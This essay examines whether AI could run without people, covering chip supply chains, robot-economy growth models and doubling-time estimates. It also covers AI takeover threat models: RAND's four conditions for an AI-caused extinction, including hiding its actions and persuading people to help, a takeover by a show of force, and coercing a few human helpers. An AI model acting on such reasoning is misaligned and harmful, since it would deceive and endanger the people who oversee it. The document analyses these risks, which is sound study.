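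Chips are harder to replace than pumps. The ones that run AI models last about five to seven years, according to the research group AI Impacts, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in history. Globaia's interactive map, *AI Chain*, shows about 400 places along this chain, including mines, chemical plants and chip factories.

Much of the skill needed to make chips exists only in people's heads. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be profitable, and that a generally intelligent AI could work out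 the rest by reading and experimenting.

Google's crystal-growing experiments give each of them some support, since a Gemini model found workable recipes but people had to repair the leaking furnace.

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to keep today's AI systems running, and Lee agrees. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain, record which steps are done by people and which by machines, and track how the number of people changes.

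A small group of AI systems might get by with much less. Suppose everyone had died and a capable AI was running on one chip, with a solar panel and two robots. It wouldn't need a power grid, and it could scavenge chips and solar cells from empty buildings for a long time. This works only if a model that capable can run on so little hardware, which nobody has shown. The scavenged chips would eventually wear out, so the robots would have to rebuild some kind of chip industry before then.

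### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 a RAND team studied whether AI could cause human extinction, and one of the conditions it identified was that the AI could survive without people. Michael Vermeer, the lead author of RAND's paper on hijacked robots, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tested this against scenarios involving nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, so the collapse of society wasn't enough. They considered whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would want to.

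They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it, because it would still have work to do after society began to collapse

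Vermeer writes that an AI would need all four to succeed, and that someone could plausibly build one that had them, perhaps unintentionally. Attackers have taken over individual plants, and strangers have run small errands for AI agents, but this evidence about control and persuasion falls far short of what these scenarios require. No AI system has shown that it can carry on without people.

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, objected that those who seize power usually do it by showing enough force to make resistance seem pointless, rather than by killing everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, with about 9 million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. An AI that took control this way would then have unlimited time to do anything else, including causing extinction. The Observatory also saw no reason why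 a very capable AI would limit itself to the three threats that RAND studied.

An AI in control could make people run the power stations while it built machines to replace them, which is a good objection to treating extinction as a single campaign that an AI has to win quickly. But the AI could take its time only while people kept working and it kept getting chips. In the Second World War, Germany had troops in the Netherlands and a civil service that carried on under them, and still lost the country after five years. An AI would need some equivalent of those troops and that civil service for longer than five years.

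### Why outliving people requires machines

If an AI with long-term goals killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain, it would probably destroy itself too. AI Impacts adds that such an AI couldn't safely rely on skills it had never tested. It would first have to practise making chips and maintaining a power grid, which people could detect much more easily than hidden intentions. The risk of destroying itself wouldn't deter an AI that doesn't care about its own survival, or one that overestimates its skills.

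An AI could rule over people, or kill both them and itself, without any robots. However, the forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that to rule a world without people, an AI would need robotic infrastructure that works independently of them. Some people expect this infrastructure to be nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves and build things with atomic precision. Such machines would be quick to make and hard to notice, but nobody knows how to build them.

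The post argues that ordinary robots and factories could do the job instead, with chip factories as the main difficulty. They would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy, which would be hard to hide. But an AI wouldn't have to hide them if people were already building them for profit.

### Three stages of automation

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes how that could happen in three stages. They call the note rough and say they aren't very confident in its methods or conclusions.

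In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a camera and microphone while an AI system watches and gives advice, and other AI systems reorganise the factory. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that directing workers better could about double output, running firms better could triple it, and moving people from office jobs to manual work could double it again. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to a tenfold gain.

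That looks optimistic. The best firms do well partly because they employ good workers, so the first two factors probably overlap. Twice as many manual workers would also need more tools and machines before they could produce twice as much. But this stage could begin early, because it needs no new robots and the wearable equipment already exists.

In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Many factories would make parts for one another's machines, so they could reproduce as a group, though no single robot would copy itself.

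The third stage is nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar argue that small machines can copy themselves faster than large ones, and they use living things as a guide to how fast this could get. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but unlike the machines, they don't have to manufacture computer chips. This stage has the least evidence of the three.

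### How long a robot takes to make another

The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years. To estimate how quickly robots could double once they build themselves, Davidson and Hadshar begin with an imaginary robot that can do any manual job. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works day and night, which triples its output, and is twice as productive as the average worker, so its work is worth $40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, then

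$100,000 ÷ $240,000 per year ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

That is how long the robot would take to pay for another one. (Binder's six weeks comes from the same kind of sum with a cheaper robot.)

The $100,000 includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the maker spreads that cost over many years of production. If the number of robots doubles every year, the number of factories must double too, and the maker has to recover the cost of each factory in about a year. If the maker now spreads that cost over ten years, the factory would then add ten times as much to the cost of each robot.

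Suppose that $20,000 of the robot's cost pays for the factory over ten years. (The figure is invented.) If the doubling time is *T* years, the factory's share rises to $20,000 × 10 ÷ *T*, and the robot has to earn the total within *T* years:

$80,000 + $200,000 ÷ *T* = $240,000 × *T*

The solution is *T* ≈ 1.1 years, so the doubling time rises from five months to about thirteen. Building factories in a hurry also costs extra. Davidson and Hadshar think these corrections raise the doubling time to one or two years, and that cheap AI engineering and management could lower it to about a year or less.

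They check this against American manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce as much value as their equipment and buildings are worth, though better management by AI might shorten this. The two methods roughly agree, but both depend on the assumption that AI can already do all the work. Elsewhere in the note they expect the first doublings to take "a few years", so the estimate of a year is best read as an order of magnitude.

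Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar use past falls in the cost of other products to estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

### Binder's model of a machine economy

A robot also needs steel, electricity and roads, which other industries produce. Binder's model includes these industries by using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes electricity, ore and machining. Other tables record the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

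In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, Binder models about 400 industries from the 2017 tables with robots and computers in place of workers. He calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they used all their output to expand.

A much smaller economy shows how this works. Suppose it has 100 machines and produces only steel and more machines:

- 80 machines make one tonne of steel each per year, or 80 tonnes in total.
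- 20 machines build four new machines each per year, using one tonne of steel for each, or 80 new machines in total.
- 10 old machines wear out.

The economy ends the year with 170 machines. If it keeps the same proportions, it doubles in about 16 months. If people take half the new machines for other uses, it ends the year with 130 and takes more than two and a half years to double.

The proportions of different machines matter too. If 50 machines made steel and another 50 built new machines, the second group could build 200 a year but would have enough steel for only 50. The present US economy has a similar problem because it produces a lot of services and consumer goods but relatively little machinery.

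Binder adds costs and delays to his model step by step. The figures below assume that plants run around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance:

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Plus dearer mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Plus time for construction and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
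| Plus consumption by people | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the growth rate. Robot prices affect it surprisingly little. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder expects, the doubling time is still about a year and a half, not counting the later corrections.

Today's economy grows far more slowly than the one in Binder's model because a new factory is useless without people to staff it, while in the model the factory's owner can build the workers too. Binder estimates that people consume about four-fifths of what today's economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

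These growth rates assume an economy that already has the right proportions. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also models the transition from today's economy, using energy as a measure of overall size. In the model, energy production takes about four years to double and then about two more to double again. The number of robots grows from almost none to more than 20 million in about four years.

Binder's model of what would follow from full automation is persuasive. His estimate is cautious because he assumes no inventions beyond those needed to replace workers. But he also assumes that AI can do every necessary job, and the tables contain no evidence about whether it can. He acknowledges that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation doesn't happen.

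### Adoption and supply chains

Working technology can take a long time to spread. Lee saw small delivery robots on a university campus six years before the debate and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that reliability, maintenance and low profits held them back more than any missing breakthrough did. Even after someone builds a humanoid with all the abilities it needs, he expects that producing 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones will take 10 to 20 years.

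Binder replies that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years of adoption make little difference. That is reasonable in a forecast for the whole century, but a few years could matter a great deal to a government that wants to see the change coming and respond.

Denain and Rivière (2026) examine the supply chain for humanoid robots in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a slow, strong movement. If every suitable reducer now produced went into humanoids, the supply would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year.

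Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, they think, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The closest precedents come from wars. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, but the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, so production could eventually grow faster if robots built robots. Binder's 20 million robots in four years would probably require production near the upper end of their range.

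Averages for whole industries can also hide a shortage of one essential product. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chips might be the bottleneck. Binder answered that chips are only a small part of the equipment a machine economy needs, but he accepted that his model might miss a bottleneck inside a larger industry. This seems to be the model's most serious practical weakness, since an economy with plenty of steel but no replacement chips would still lose its AI.

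Raw materials are less of a problem. The IMF reports that prices of many metals used in data centres have jumped. But Binder calculates that mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would barely slow growth. Oil would run short, though, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

### The last tasks

Jobs that still need people could limit total output, but Binder argues that output could grow a lot before reaching that limit. For example, if five people work on each of 20 equally demanding tasks and machines take over 19 of them, all 100 people can do the last one. Output can then grow twentyfold before the economy runs out of workers.

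The calculation assumes that those people can learn the remaining task and get to where it needs doing, and Lee doubts both. If machines can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there for the last 1%, and the same is true of every telephone pole and crawl space. He thinks the work would take far more than a few thousand people, and possibly many millions.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build this problem into a model of economic growth. They treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that unlimited output from some tasks can't make up for a shortage in another. They fit the model to the history of American automation and use it to project future growth. In their projection, growth speeds up, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

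These figures come from a January draft and could change, partly because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had already taken over. Their March draft lowers one important estimate, the gap between how fast machines and workers improve, from at least 5 percentage points a year to at least 3.

Jones and Tonetti model an economy that automates its tasks gradually, as it has in the past, while Binder starts once AI can do all the work that matters for production. Both could be right if the last tasks take decades to automate. AI has recently taken over programming much faster than past automation would suggest, which counts against a slow forecast for office work. There is less evidence that repairs and construction are being automated this quickly.

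Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while making some of its dangers arrive sooner, since damage to one link can do great harm. An attacker needs to break only one of the links that a self-sufficient AI has to keep working.

### Whether people would refuse

People could also decide not to build a machine economy. Binder expects regulation to slow it but thinks a lasting ban would be very hard to maintain. If one American state banned the robots, a neighbouring one would welcome them, and a country that held back would soon have a much smaller industrial base than one that didn't. He may underestimate governments, which can restrict a few chip factories more easily than thousands of workshops. Even so, competition would certainly put countries that refused at an economic disadvantage.

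Whether people would refuse an AI that was trying to take control is a separate question. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace everyone, but he doesn't believe people would put up with it, and he hopes they wouldn't.

If AI depended on tens of millions of people, their refusal to cooperate would be a powerful safeguard, because no one could secretly recruit or coerce that many. It would protect much less if the number fell to a few thousand. Cotra worries particularly about this stage, when a small number of willing or coerced helpers might be enough. So the danger could grow well before AI became fully self-sufficient, while most of the remaining workers thought they had ordinary jobs.

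None of these growth models requires an AI to seize anything. Owners build the factories because they expect to profit, and could keep control of them. The models estimate how quickly machines could make human labour unnecessary, but they can't show who would be in charge afterwards.

### What the machines would look like

A self-sufficient AI would need machines that could do almost any physical job, including repairs nobody planned for. Cotra thinks this will take general-purpose robots, because there are too many small tasks to design a machine for each. Davidson and Hadshar expect many of the early robots to be humanoids, since most equipment suits human workers. In the forum post on robotic infrastructure, humanoids also operate machinery built for people.

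Lee treats humanoids as an early warning. If companies mostly buy specialised robots and hire people for the last 1% of the work, he expects people to remain essential. If companies can replace people with humanoids in a growing share of jobs, he thinks that share could reach 100% after a decade or so. He adds that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most jobs if their owners fitted bigger knobs to the machines. But owners who change their machines have less reason to keep the robots human-shaped.

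Davidson and Hadshar expect other designs to replace humanoids for this reason. Binder bases his robot costs on humanoids, but he also thinks other machines would usually do the work better. For deliveries, a driverless van makes more sense than a humanoid driving a van. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also estimates what industry would save by removing things that exist only for human staff, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. With these savings and faster construction, the machine economy doubles in a little over nine months.

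Robots of any shape make up only a small part of what such an economy produces:

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share in Binder's fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Binder warns against taking the shares too literally, because prices would change as the economy grew. But in the model, far more of the economy's effort goes into buildings, machine tools and metal than into robots. Humanoids would be most useful early on, when robots still had to work in factories, mines and power stations designed for people.
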